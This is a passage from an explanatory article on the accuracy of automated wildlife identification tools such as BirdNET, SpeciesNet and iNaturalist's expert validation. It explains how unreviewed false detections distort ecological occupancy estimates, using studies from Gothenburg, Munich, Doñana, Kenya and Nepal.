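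Averages also hide errors on rare species. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 62% for a general image classifier on photographs of 90 species. The classifier was at least 90% accurate for 48 species and misidentified every photograph of 26 others. Hardly any species had an accuracy near 62%, and that figure would not have helped someone studying one of the 26.

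### The Gothenburg recordings

For *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings* (2025), Eldesoky, Gil and colleagues left recorders at 30 sites in Gothenburg, Sweden, in spring 2024 and collected 10,691 hours of sound that was new to BirdNET. They limited BirdNET to 343 species that people had reported from the city. With a very low confidence threshold of 0.1, it returned 4.7 million detections, covering 338 of those species.

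At a threshold of 0.85, 206 species remained. Lowering it to 0.80 added 15 species, each with one or two detections. An ornithologist listened to these detections and found that all were false. To check whether the threshold had excluded real birds, the team then picked nine species that had never scored 0.85 but could well live at the sites, including the skylark and the wryneck. The ornithologist checked 442 one-minute recordings for these nine species, and every detection was false.

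A threshold of 0.85 did not solve the problem either. The ornithologist next checked up to 50 recordings for each of the 206 species detected above it, 5,007 in all. Every checked detection was right for 26 species and wrong for 146. About 70% of the species on the raw list above 0.85 were therefore listed wrongly, except for any that had real detections outside the sample.

Most of the individual records were nevertheless good. Eldesoky and colleagues trained a second model on the ornithologist's decisions, used it to estimate the probability that each unchecked record was correct, and dropped those at 50% or less. The final dataset kept 239,597 of the 250,472 records above 0.85, or about 96%, but only 61 species. Using the raw output would have done modest harm to a study of how often common birds sing, but it would have made a species count more than three times too high.

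A stricter threshold can remove more false records but also discards true ones. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested a British mammal classifier on 234 records, mostly from garden cameras. At least 80% of its hedgehog labels were right at every threshold they tried, but at the strictest, 0.95, it found only 12% of the hedgehogs. For badgers, which made up just eight of the records, fewer than half of the labels were right until the threshold reached 0.95, so no single setting suited both animals. Retraining with 2,341 more images improved the scores overall, but the model still missed many hedgehogs.

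### Unfamiliar places

Domain shift is the loss of accuracy when a classifier is used with places, equipment or species unlike those in its training data. Fergus describes an earlier experiment in which Schneider and colleagues trained classifiers on 47,279 images from Canadian parks. The best one was right 95.6% of the time at the cameras it was trained on and 68.7% at other cameras, so its error rate rose about sevenfold.

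One cause of errors is the background. A fixed camera takes thousands of pictures of the same trees, and if most of the animals it photographs are elk, a classifier can score well by associating those trees with elk. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that such models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals. Something similar may happen with phone photographs. A user in *Use of trail camera images by CV?* reported that iNaturalist's model often suggests anoles, a group of lizards, for pictures of vegetation where they might live but none is visible.

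Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found in *To crop or not to crop* that cropping each picture to the animal raised the average score across species by around 25%, though accuracy still falls outside the ecosystems used in training, and small animals remain difficult. Alison, Pegoraro and colleagues conclude in *Insect monitoring without pitfalls* that many insect models generalise poorly to new communities and conditions, and that identifying the species is still not feasible for many groups.

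Training on regional images is another remedy, with some support from the African test. A two-stage classifier trained on 52,292 regional images identified the exact species in 90.1% of the pictures, compared with 53.0% for SpeciesNet. The comparison is biased towards the regional model, because the test included only animals on that model's list, or their close relatives, and counted SpeciesNet's vague labels as wrong. Regional data alone were also not enough. Two single-stage models trained on the same data reached only about 55%, largely because they detected no animal in roughly a quarter of the images.

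### Look-alikes, darkness and missing species

The regional African model most often confused animals of similar shape, often at night. It labelled 93 impala images as common duiker, 90 spotted hyena images as jackal and 76 aardvark images as giant pangolin. Night cameras use infrared light, which removes colour, and the animal is often partly out of the frame. In Fergus's test, the classifier labelled all three red squirrel images as grey squirrels. The mistake matters in Britain, where the law protects the red squirrel and treats the grey as an invasive species. All three images came from one sequence, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

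Species can also sound alike. In Gothenburg, the ornithologist identified one of BirdNET's firecrest detections as a goldcrest, a close relative that BirdNET had not correctly reported in any checked recording.

Some species are missing from a classifier's list, as the musky rat-kangaroo was from SpeciesNet's. Fergus also tested DeepFaune, a European classifier from a French consortium, which has no label for muntjac and so could never identify one correctly. A classifier will assign an unlisted animal to whichever listed species scores highest, unless it has an "unknown" option or can move up to a broader group. Katie Murray, a researcher quoted in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, warns that the result can be a system that works badly but appears very confident.

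Changes in taxonomy create the same gap. One of the Colombian cameras photographed a porcupine, *Coendou vossi*, that scientists described as a separate species only in 2025. The AI gave it an older name that is still common in public sources.

Adding species to the list can also introduce errors. Fergus's classifier had a longer list of British species than DeepFaune, and its first version labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that did not occur in the test images. DeepFaune gave the fallow deer label to only six images. Of the newer version's 242 false muntjac identifications, 203 were roe deer. Most false reports of a rare species may therefore come from one similar, common species, and a reviewer who knows which one can find them quickly.

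### Errors that repeat at one site

Some mistakes recur at the same place. A camera takes several frames of each visit, so one misidentified roe deer can produce several false muntjac records. A stump that resembles a sleeping cat can be misidentified again the next month. Forty records of a species at one site can all come from one mistake, so they may be weaker evidence than they appear.

Eldesoky and colleagues treated a detection as suspect if there was no other of the same species within nine seconds. This helps catch one-off errors, but a noise that repeatedly resembles a bird call will pass the check. Repetition in test data also makes results look more certain than they are. Fergus's 20,212 images came from 5,579 sequences, so the analysis estimated uncertainty by resampling whole sequences instead of single images.

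A better classifier does not necessarily stop empty images from being labelled as animals. Both versions of Fergus's software used the same MegaDetector model to find animals, and both put an animal label on the same 848 of the 2,857 empty images. The second version often chose a different animal, but it had no "empty" label to use instead. Most of the boxes MegaDetector drew were on background, but in a random sample of 48 of these supposedly empty images, Fergus found at least five that contained an animal, such as a grey squirrel or a blackbird, that the human labels had missed.

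## How reliable are the people who check?

To test a classifier, researchers compare its answers with an expert's and count every difference as the classifier's mistake. They rarely have a better reference, since most photographs and sound clips come without a specimen or a DNA sample. But experts make mistakes too. Fergus rechecked 48 images that had been labelled empty and found an animal in at least five, so about a tenth of the software's apparent errors in that sample were human errors.

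If an expert names 95% of records correctly, a perfect classifier would score only 95% against that expert's answers. A classifier that was also right 95% of the time but made unrelated mistakes would score about 90%. Shared mistakes raise the score because they count as correct answers, and a model trained on people's labels is likely to share some of their mistakes.

### Song thrushes in Munich

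For *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025), Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues put a recorder on the roof of a housing complex in Munich. Between June and October 2021 it recorded one minute in every ten around dawn. Two of the researchers listened to all 930 minutes, inspected the spectrograms, and identified 9,466 vocalisations of 23 species. The team then ran BirdNET on the same recordings and at first treated the experts' list as complete.

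Run with its default settings and given the week of the year, BirdNET reported all 23 species on the experts' list and 70 others. With the best settings, which included a confidence threshold of 0.80, it reported 20 species. Eighteen were on the list, and the other two, song thrush and house martin, counted as false positives. The researchers then listened again to up to 50 detections of each species. The single house martin detection was an error, but all 14 song thrush detections were right, so the experts had missed a species in recordings they had gone through minute by minute.

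Even after this correction, the experts had found 23 of the 24 species and BirdNET had found 19. BirdNET's result is also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the software's settings by comparing 1,944 combinations with the experts' answers for these same recordings.

The second listen covered only what BirdNET had reported. Nobody rechecked the five species that only the experts had named, and any bird that both BirdNET and the experts had missed would remain unrecorded. The listeners also knew which species BirdNET had proposed, which may have made them more likely to hear it, though they seem unlikely to have mistakenly confirmed a song thrush 14 times.

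### How iNaturalist tests its records

iNaturalist has compared its records with expert opinion on a much larger scale. In each of its accuracy experiments, iNaturalist draws a random sample of records and asks qualified users, whom it calls validators, to identify each one as precisely as they can before a deadline. To qualify for a species, a user must have been the first to suggest it on at least three records where somebody later agreed. The analysis assumes that validators do not make mistakes, and it sorts the records into three groups:

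- A record is correct if the validators give the same name or a more precise one.
- It is incorrect if they name something else, or if they reject the existing name as more precise than the evidence allows.
- It is uncertain if they give only a broader name without rejecting the existing one, if they contradict each other, or if no qualified person responds.

A single photograph can fall into any of the three groups, depending on the validator's response. For example, an identification of a butterfly as a painted lady counts as correct if the validator agrees. It counts as incorrect if the validator thinks the photograph cannot rule out a similar species and formally disagrees, and as uncertain if the validator answers "genus *Vanessa*" without knowing the species.

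The first experiment, in January 2024, used 1,000 records, and 887 of the 1,232 people invited took part. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 95% of the Research Grade records were correct, 3% were uncertain and 2% were incorrect. According to iNaturalist, the second experiment, also with 1,000 records, found that 97% of Research Grade records were correct, as were 79% of "Needs ID" records, which still lack enough agreement. The sample then grew to 10,000, and both iNaturalist (2024) and iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) again reported 95% for Research Grade.

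The 79% figure includes vague names. A "Needs ID" record labelled only "plants" counts as correct if it shows a plant. iNaturalist therefore scores precision separately, giving 100% to a species name and 25% to the name of a genus with four species. In the first experiment, average precision was 99% for Research Grade records but 75% for Research Grade and "Needs ID" records together.

### What the uncertain records do to the headline

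In the fifth experiment, in December 2025, iNaturalist found about 5,000 Research Grade records correct, 450 uncertain and 76 incorrect. This result is better or worse than the first experiment's, depending on how one counts the uncertain records.

| Uncertain records counted as | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 94.9% correct | About 91% correct |
| Left out | 97.5% correct | About 98.5% correct |
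| Right | 97.6% correct | About 98.6% correct |

iNaturalist's headline uses the first method, so it fell by about four percentage points although the share of records judged incorrect also fell. A likely reason is that iNaturalist contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before, and more records went without a review.

iNaturalist describes the uncertain records as ones that qualified validators did not review in time, and considers many of them almost certainly correct. But the scoring rules also put records in this group after somebody has reviewed them. In the first experiment, only 3 of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records had no response from a qualified validator. For seven, validators would go no further than a broader name, and for four they contradicted each other.

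Records that nobody reviews are also likely to include more obscure species, for which errors are more common. If a tenth of the 450 uncertain records were wrong, the error rate for Research Grade would rise from 1.4% to 2.2%. If a third were wrong, it would be about 4%.

Of the 13 incorrect records in the first experiment, validators gave eight a different identification and judged that three had been identified more precisely than the evidence allowed. The other two combined photographs of different organisms. The first eight matter most for mapping where a species lives, and they made up 1.5% of the 534 Research Grade records.

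### An average made mostly of easy species

iNaturalist points out that common, easily identified species such as mallards and monarch butterflies dominate the average. Accuracy can be much lower elsewhere. In the third experiment, 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%. By December 2025, when iNaturalist had pooled more than 18,600 Research Grade records from all the experiments, its estimate for rare North American insects was 76%, with an interval of 64% to 85%. That estimate rests on only 74 records.

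For many groups, the sample is still too small to estimate accuracy usefully. After two experiments, it contained only five Research Grade records of rare African insects, and the interval for their accuracy ran from 15% to 95%. A random sample of the whole database can be used to estimate its overall accuracy, but a researcher who studies African insects needs a separate sample of them. iNaturalist reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and suggested a future experiment that would oversample rare species.

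### How somebody becomes a validator

The qualifying rule measures agreement with other users, and people can agree on a wrong name. Suppose a few enthusiasts confidently identify a difficult bee to species when most specialists would stop at genus. The enthusiasts confirm each other's identifications, so they soon qualify as validators for that species. The specialists may not qualify for it, because iNaturalist matches validators to the name a record already has. A commenter on the third experiment raised this problem, which would make the experiment least likely to detect mistakes that a whole group of identifiers shares.

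The rule also admits people who have relied on iNaturalist's image model. One validator in that experiment received a record of the plant genus *Diplotaxis*, but had never identified the genus for anyone else and had named it on three of their own records by accepting suggestions they could not really verify.

Each record has about four validators, so one unqualified person usually does little harm. iNaturalist also asks people to give a broad name when they are unsure. Several commenters wanted to require more than three identifications. But a stricter rule would leave more records without a validator, especially records of the rare species we know least about, and would increase the share of uncertain records again.

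People who qualify as experts in one region may also be sent records from another where identification is harder. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a forum thread about the 2026 experiment, a user in Tasmania explained that they qualified as an expert in several plant or animal genera because Tasmania has only a few species of each, which makes them easy to tell apart. iNaturalist then sent this user records from mainland Australia, which has more species, and the user could identify them only to genus. Such answers do not make a record incorrect, but they can add to the uncertain share.

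### The dispute over the 2026 results

The sixth experiment sampled 10,000 records from as far back as 2012. In the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, a user who had studied the charts reported that the shares of incorrect and uncertain records rose gradually with the year of observation. One possible reason is that the platform now covers more difficult species and less well-documented regions. Newer users may also have less experience. One identifier also blamed mass events, which leave behind poor records from people who no longer use the site.

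Others doubted that there was a trend. iNaturalist checked all the records at about the same time, so people had had many more years to correct the older ones. Even if records uploaded today were as good as those from 2017, they would look worse until the community had corrected them.

The earliest and latest years also had few records, with 24 from 2015, 45 from 2016 and only five weeks' worth from 2026, compared with about 500 for more recent full years. Even with a 10% error rate, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in twelve. One participant thought the figures from 2017 to 2024 were close enough to be a flat line.

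The objections are strong enough that the charts should not count as evidence of declining quality, but they do not prove that quality is stable. A fairer test would compare records at the same age. Callaghan and colleagues note that researchers can obtain the full history of identifications, so an analyst could look up the name each sampled record had one year after upload and compare it with the validators' answer. That would separate changes in the quality of the records from differences in how long people have had to correct them.

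### When specialists disagree

Validators contradicted each other on 1.6% of records in the first experiment and 1.2% in the second. If four validators checked each record independently, rates this low would mean that each disagreed with the others on only about one record in 300. The rates are low partly because some species are easy to identify, and partly because an unsure validator can avoid a conflict by choosing a broader name. Validators could also see each other's answers, which iNaturalist acknowledges may hide some disagreement.

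When validators disagreed, it was often about how sure to be. In three of the four conflicts over Research Grade records in the first experiment, one validator accepted the species and another thought a similar species was still possible. In the fourth, one chose a species and the other a hybrid. iNaturalist originally advised people to give the most precise name they thought was 99.99% certain, but after the experiment it described the rule as about 99%. Two specialists who see the same features can give different answers because one requires more evidence.

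An earlier experiment tried to keep validators from influencing each other. Loarie (2017) proposed in a mailing-list thread, *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, that specialists be recruited to identify records "blind". iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment update* reports an early analysis of more than 3,000 expert identifications, in which 92% of the sampled records were correct, assuming the expert was always right. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* describes a later analysis of records that already had an agreed species name, in which the figure was about 85% overall, 91% for birds and 65% for insects.

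Some of the difference between specialists and the community is due to the specialists. The blind test hid the observers' comments, so one participant sometimes didn't know which plant to look at and identified the wrong one. The lower figure for insects may also partly reflect differences over how much a photograph can show. If the expert would stop at genus, the analysis classed a species name as "too specific" rather than accurate.

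The right identification can change after everyone has agreed on one. A validator in the 2024 experiment received a record with five matching identifications, all reasonable when people made them. iNaturalist had since added a broader group for species that are hard to separate, and the validator chose that instead. Another user changed their own identification while the validator was still writing about the case. The Western Australian plant *Geleznowia* had a similar history. Errors of this kind do not show that the original identifiers were careless.

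### Names that people copy

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to an answer they have already seen. On iNaturalist, the image model can suggest a name before the observer has chosen one. The next person sees the observer's choice, and a validator sees the whole discussion.

Comparisons between the blind and open tests are consistent with anchoring but cannot establish it. The blind test found about 85% of Research Grade records correct, whereas the open tests in 2024 found 95% to 97%. However, the open tests used different samples and scoring rules. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* also compared records with the ordinary, non-blind identifications of three botanists in southern California, and found agreement eight or nine percentage points higher than in the blind test. But the botanists looked only at plants, mostly in a region they knew well, and one of them had supplied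 most of the identifications.

Specialists may be less swayed by an existing name than beginners are. An expert on South African proteas wrote in the same thread that an existing name prompts experts to look again, because they know which species people confuse. A commenter on the first 2024 experiment wrote that museum specialists see old labels when they re-examine specimens, and nobody objects. The protea expert also admitted that people in southern Africa often agree with a specialist because of their reputation, so a record can gain several confirmations that add no new evidence.

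How often people accept the image model's suggestions without judging for themselves cannot be determined from the site's records. Experienced identifiers say they select suggestions to avoid typing on a phone, even when they already know the species, and the records don't distinguish their clicks from those of beginners who cannot tell whether a suggestion is right.

One commenter proposed giving the same difficult photographs to two groups and showing only one group the existing names and the model's suggestions. If some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, comparing the groups would show how often people accept a mistake they would not have made themselves.

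The image collection ImageNet shows what can happen when the people checking names don't know enough to reject wrong ones. Its makers found pictures through an image search and asked members of the public to check them. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick asked 20 experts on different animal groups to re-examine 13,450 pictures of wild animals from the part of ImageNet that developers use for testing. The experts found that 12.3% had the wrong label, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

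Almost every picture labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species, showed a domestic ferret. The search had probably returned pictures of the far more common pet, and the checkers accepted them. A classifier that correctly rejected the label for those pictures would have lost marks.

### What a second opinion is worth

Research Grade needs at least two matching identifications. How much the second adds depends on whether that person has checked the record. Suppose two people each get 10% of records wrong, always giving the same wrong name, as they might if one species has a common look-alike. If they work independently, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of records.

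Now suppose the second person copies the first person's identification for half of the records and identifies the rest independently. When the first person is wrong, the second repeats the mistake in all of the copied records and in 10% of the others, or 55% in total, so both are wrong on 5.5% of all records. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of records the second person copies, the two agree on a wrong name for a share *e*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*e*) of the records.

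| Second person copies | Records on which the two agree | Agreed records that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 91% | 6.0% |
| Always | 100% | 10.0% |

When people copy an identification instead of making their own, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. A project that judged its data by how often people agreed would mistake this for an improvement.

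The example assumes the worst case, in which everyone who makes a mistake chooses the same wrong name. If people made different mistakes, they would seldom agree on a wrong name. The individual error rate is also far below 10% for an easy species such as the mallard. Both points help explain how iNaturalist can have an overall Research Grade error rate of 1% or 2% even if many people copy each other. The example fits difficult species better. Two people can also share a mistake without copying, for instance if both use a field guide that leaves out the rarer of two similar species.

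Copying also affects the accuracy experiments. iNaturalist argued in 2024 that validators' mistakes could make its accuracy estimate too high or too low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a validator makes random mistakes on 1% of all the records. The validator will reject about ten correct names and accept hardly any wrong ones, so the experiment will count about 30 errors. If a validator instead accepts half of the wrong names because they are already there, the experiment will count only ten. Using several validators reduces random mistakes, but it reduces copied ones much less if every validator sees the same name.

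Additional confirmations also remove fewer errors when people copy earlier names. If two people have agreed on a wrong name for 5.5% of records, a third person who copies them half the time reduces the share on which all three are wrong to 3.0%. A third person with the same 10% error rate who cannot see the earlier names reduces it to 0.55%.

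## What do unreviewed errors do to scientific results?

Independent reviewers remove many errors, but most records in a large camera or sound survey are never reviewed. Ecologists usually use these records to estimate what share of sites a species occupies or to test whether it avoids farmland. Many misidentifications do not affect the results, but a few false reports of a species, spread over many sites, can change them greatly.

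### How false reports accumulate

Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a species on 1% of days at camera sites where the species does not live. The chance that such a site goes 100 days without a false report is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of these sites will have at least one. If the species lives at 20% of all sites and the survey always finds it there, it will appear in the data at those 20% plus 63% of the other 80%, or about 71% of sites.

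In general, if *ψ* is the true share of occupied sites, *f* the share of days with a false report at an empty site, and *n* the number of days, the apparent share is 1 − (1 − *ψ*)(1 − *f*)^*n*. For a species that lives at 20% of sites, this gives:

| Days of recording | Apparent share, false reports on 1% of days | Apparent share, false reports on 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 21% |
| 30 | 41% | 22% |
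| 100 | 71% | 28% |
| 365 | 98% | 44% |

When errors go unreviewed, more fieldwork makes the result worse and can create a false trend. If a project ran its cameras for 30 days one year and 100 days the next, the species would appear to spread from 41% to 71% of sites, even though no animal had moved.

Even a classifier that makes one false report in about 50,000 pictures will produce a false report on about 1% of days at a camera that takes 500 pictures a day.

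The calculation assumes that errors occur independently on different days. Errors that recur at one site, such as those caused by a cat-shaped stump, cause less inflation because they don't affect other sites.

### Why missed detections do less harm

Surveys miss animals, and ecologists designed occupancy models to allow for this. Suppose each site gets five visits, *ψ* is the chance that the species lives at a site, and *p* is the chance that a visit to an occupied site records it. The probability of recording the species on only the second and fifth visits is *ψp*²(1 − *p*)³. The probability of never recording it is *ψ*(1 − *p*)⁵ + (1 − *ψ*), because either the species lives there and goes unrecorded on all five visits, or it does not live there.

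The software fits *ψ* and *p* to the data from all sites together. It estimates *p* from how often the species reappears at sites with at least one record, then uses *p* to estimate how many of the sites without records are occupied.

An occupancy model that takes every record as proof that the species lives at a site will count the site as occupied after a single false record. *A classification-occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (2025) warns that such false positives inflate occupancy estimates and can distort the apparent effect of habitat.

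For example, imagine 100 sites, 20 of them occupied, with five visits each and a 50% chance of recording the species on each visit to an occupied site. On average, the standard model would give these results:

| Classifier | Sites with at least one report | Estimated occupied sites |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 19 | 20 |
| Misses the species on half of the visits that recorded it | 15 | 20 |
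| Reports it falsely on 5% of visits to empty sites | 37 | 44 |

The classifier that misses half of the detections makes the estimate less precise but does little other harm. The classifier that makes false reports more than doubles the estimate, and the model's correction for missed detections adds to the error. False reports seldom recur at the same site, so the model estimates a detection probability (*p*) of about 32% instead of 50%. It then adds several more sites to the estimate as places where the survey missed the species.

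This protection against missed detections fails for a species that the classifier never names, because the model has no records of it to work from. Statisticians have also built models that allow for false positives, but these need additional information or assumptions.

### Rabbits and badgers in Doñana

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, tested how much unreviewed errors matter, using 35 cameras at random points in Doñana National Park in south-western Spain. Three mammalogists labelled the pictures, and their 51,588 labels served as the reference. They also rechecked 1,357 pictures that experts had called empty but in which MegaDetector had found something, and changed the labels on 370.

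The team compared the experts with volunteers and two classifiers. The volunteers worked on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research, and a picture of an animal usually needed five matching answers. One classifier, EfficientNet, was trained mostly on pictures taken in the park. The team ran the other, DeepFaune, at 0.25, the lowest confidence threshold it allows.

The volunteers had higher precision than either classifier for every type of animal, by day and by night. The classifiers had higher recall at night for four of the five animal groups. They were also much faster. The volunteers took about 443 days to label some 677,000 pictures, which EfficientNet could have labeled in about 21 hours.

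The team then fitted occupancy models to the first 30 days of data from each method. The table gives the median predicted occupancy across the park for three of the groups.

| Group | Pictures in the reference set | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 13,073 | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Badger | 129 | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 439 | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

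Every method gave about the right answer for deer, which live almost everywhere in the park, because there were few empty sites where false reports could raise the estimate. Rabbits and hares are absent from most of the park, and the classifiers' estimates for them were two to three times too high. This could mislead park managers, because the endangered Iberian lynx depends on rabbits, which disease has greatly reduced. From DeepFaune's figures, managers could conclude that the lynx has prey across three-quarters of the park.

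DeepFaune's estimate for badgers was seven percentage points below the experts', which is reasonable if only one figure is needed for the whole park. But its predictions stayed between about 66% and 73% for nearly the whole park, whereas the experts' ranged from 40% to 81%. DeepFaune's predictions would therefore be almost no help in deciding which part of the park to protect for badgers. The classifiers also understated the variation in the maps for wild boar and red fox, with estimates too high where the animals were scarce and too low where they were common.

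These results come from 35 cameras in one park, so a false report at a single site changes the share of sites with records by almost three percentage points. To test other conditions, Santoro and colleagues simulated surveys of 200 sites with five visits each. They varied how common the species was and how easy it was to detect, and added errors so that precision and recall each ranged from 50% to 100%. Precision had by far the largest effect on the accuracy of the occupancy estimates, with a standardised effect about 23 times that of recall.

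Oddly, when precision was low, the simulation's estimates got worse as the species became easier to detect. A simplified version with all sites alike shows why. Suppose the species lives at 40 of the 200 sites, and five visits have an 80% chance of finding it at least once where it lives. The survey then records it on about 55 visits. At 50% precision there are also about 55 false records, which would mark about 40 of the 160 empty sites as occupied. If the five visits have only a 20% chance of finding the species, there are about nine true records and nine false ones, and the false ones mark about seven empty sites as occupied.

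This relationship arises partly because the simulation sets the number of false records in proportion to the true ones. A real classifier's false reports depend mostly on how many pictures of other animals and empty scenes it processes, so they need not increase when a species becomes easier to photograph. The simulation also scattered false records at random, which puts them at more empty sites than the same number of clustered errors would. Neither choice affects the finding that precision matters more than recall, which follows from how the standard model treats a record. But the effects may differ in size in real surveys.

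### SpeciesNet with no human review

The 2026 study by Daniel Thornton's team, which skipped human review, had much more encouraging results. The team ran pictures from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala through SpeciesNet, then compared models built from its labels with models built from expert labels of the same pictures.

Washington State Magazine reports that the two sets of models agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases on measures such as where the animals occur and which environmental factors influence them. According to The Applied Ecologist's summary of the study, *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the automated models also recovered many of the same links between species and conditions such as elevation. The sites cover two very different mammal communities, so the result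 does not depend on one set of easily recognised animals.

Agreement was weaker for rare and hard-to-identify species, and the study covered only a small subset of the species that cameras may photograph. At 85–90% agreement, a report with 20 such findings would contain two or three that differ from those based on expert labels. Researchers without expert labels would not know which ones, though findings about rare and easily confused species are the most likely to differ. Some of the differences may come from the experts' mistakes.

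Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, ran a similar comparison on four fully labelled surveys in the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Where SpeciesNet could recognise the local animals, occupancy estimates from its unreviewed output differed from those of a full human review by 0.06 to 0.12 on average. If the full review put a species at 40% of sites, the automated estimate would typically be between 28% and 52%. That may be good enough to tell common species from scarce ones, but for a species that lives at 5% of sites, an error of six percentage points would be larger than the occupancy being estimated.

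In Malawi the average difference was 0.24, which is too large for most purposes. This fits a separate test in which SpeciesNet named the exact species in only about a third of the Malawian pictures. SpeciesNet also missed two species in Tabak's surveys, the Canada lynx and the nyala, an African antelope. A reader of the unreviewed results would not learn that lynx were there, even if the estimates for the other species were nearly perfect.

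Ecologists had already found that a classifier can mislabel many pictures without spoiling the analysis. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, trained a model on Central African forest animals and tested it on 23,868 pictures from 227 new camera sites in Gabon. Its top-ranked label matched the expert's for about 78% of the pictures. Its labels still gave occupancy estimates equivalent to the expert's for three of the four species tested, and equivalent counts of species at each camera.

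Four species are too few to show which kinds of animal cause problems, but the study found that leaving out uncertain labels improved the occupancy estimates. This is expected from the effect of false reports, because the model can allow for any true records discarded along with them.

### Making a classifier worse on purpose

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of training data matters. They used 82,300 labelled pictures from 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from 148 cameras in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They trained several types of classifier, then repeated the training with less data or with wrong labels on 1% to 50% of the pictures. To keep the errors realistic, they mostly replaced the correct species with one that iNaturalist users often confuse with it.

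The number of species recorded at each camera stayed close to the experts' count even when up to 10% of the labels were wrong or half of the training pictures were removed. With more wrong labels, the classifiers became less confident, so more of their answers fell below the team's 70% confidence threshold and rarer species were no longer recorded. The type of classifier made little difference.

Findings about individual species were much less reliable. In Kenya, the team estimated whether each species was more or less likely to occur far from settlements, farms and other human infrastructure. Elephants and zebras occurred more often at distant sites, and the classifiers' data showed this even when the team used only a tenth of the training pictures. The experts' data showed the same pattern for eland, a large antelope, but the classifiers' data did not.

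The automated labels also produced patterns for other species that the expert labels did not support. Grant's gazelle, for example, looks very like the far more common Thomson's gazelle, and there were 543 training pictures of the first and 5,580 of the second. The expert labels gave no clear evidence that Grant's gazelle responded to human infrastructure, but the labels from many versions of the classifier showed a response, probably because those versions confused the two gazelles. If so, a conservation plan for Grant's gazelle based on the automated labels would partly reflect the behavior of Thomson's gazelle.

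In Nepal, the question was whether species were more common inside the national park than on unprotected land. The classifiers got the right answer for chital, a deer with 8,715 training pictures, and for the grey langur, a monkey with 391. Few animals in the survey look like a langur, which may be why so few pictures were enough. The classifiers never got the right answer for nilgai, a large antelope with 185 training pictures.

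Results from the standard classifier did not show that sambar, another deer, prefer the park, but results from some of the deliberately damaged classifiers did. Bevan and colleagues concluded that this was probably an accident. As the classifiers got worse, they labelled more kinds of animal as sambar, and the false records happened to produce the right pattern. Agreement with the experts' conclusion is therefore weaker evidence of good identification than it seems, and some of the agreement in other studies may also be accidental.

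Accuracy scores did not predict these problems well. As the team added wrong labels, the classifiers' accuracy fell, but the error in the estimated responses to people or protection did not rise correspondingly. Estimates of when animals are active were more clearly affected, because they need many correct records spread over the day and night.

The test also favored the classifiers in two ways. The team divided each collection by time, so the training and test pictures came from the same cameras, with the same backgrounds. It also let the classifiers choose only among the species in the analysis, 20 in Kenya and eight in Nepal, each with at least 20 expert-labelled test pictures. The classifiers could confuse these animals with one another but could not report a species from outside the list. Errors of that second kind are why the raw BirdNET output in Gothenburg contained so many birds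 that were not there.

### Why the studies disagree

Thornton's team found that unreviewed identifications mostly led to the right conclusions, but Santoro's team found that they could triple an estimate. Both findings are believable because the studies differed in several ways that affect how much a false report can distort the results.

One difference is how common the animals were. False reports can raise a species' apparent occupancy only at sites where it is absent. In Doñana, they could raise it by at most two percentage points for deer, but by up to 76 for rabbits and hares. A study of mostly widespread species will therefore find good agreement even with a mediocre classifier. Rare species are absent from more sites and appear in fewer pictures, so a given number of false reports makes up a larger share of their records.

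The studies also measured different things, some of which are less sensitive to misidentification than others. If a classifier calls a topi an eland, the number of species counted at a camera may stay the same, because the error may remove one species and add another. A response shared by many species is also less sensitive. In an earlier draft of their study, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) found that the Kenyan mammals as a group preferred open habitat, even when the training data were heavily degraded. Most of the pictures showed grazing animals that use open ground, so confusing one with another did not change the overall result. The same confusion can distort an occupancy estimate for a single species.

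Averages across species also hide some errors. Agreement of 90% can mean that the system identifies 18 of 20 species correctly and the other two very poorly. Those two are likely to be rare species, which conservation projects often exist to protect.

The classifiers' precision also differed, partly because of their settings. SpeciesNet gives only a genus or family when its confidence in a species is too low, and in two tests about 94% of its species names were right. Leaving out the broader labels turns many potential false positives into missed detections, which the occupancy model can handle. At its lowest threshold, DeepFaune accepted many more doubtful names. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but the habitats, animals and statistical models differed too. Running SpeciesNet on the Doñana pictures, and DeepFaune at several thresholds, would show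 how much of the gap is due to the software.

Ecologists can use these differences to judge an unreviewed result. A result about widespread, distinctive animals at sites like those in the training data is probably close to what experts would have found. A result about a scarce animal with a common look-alike could be almost entirely wrong, even if the classifier has the same overall accuracy.

### Claims that rest on a few records

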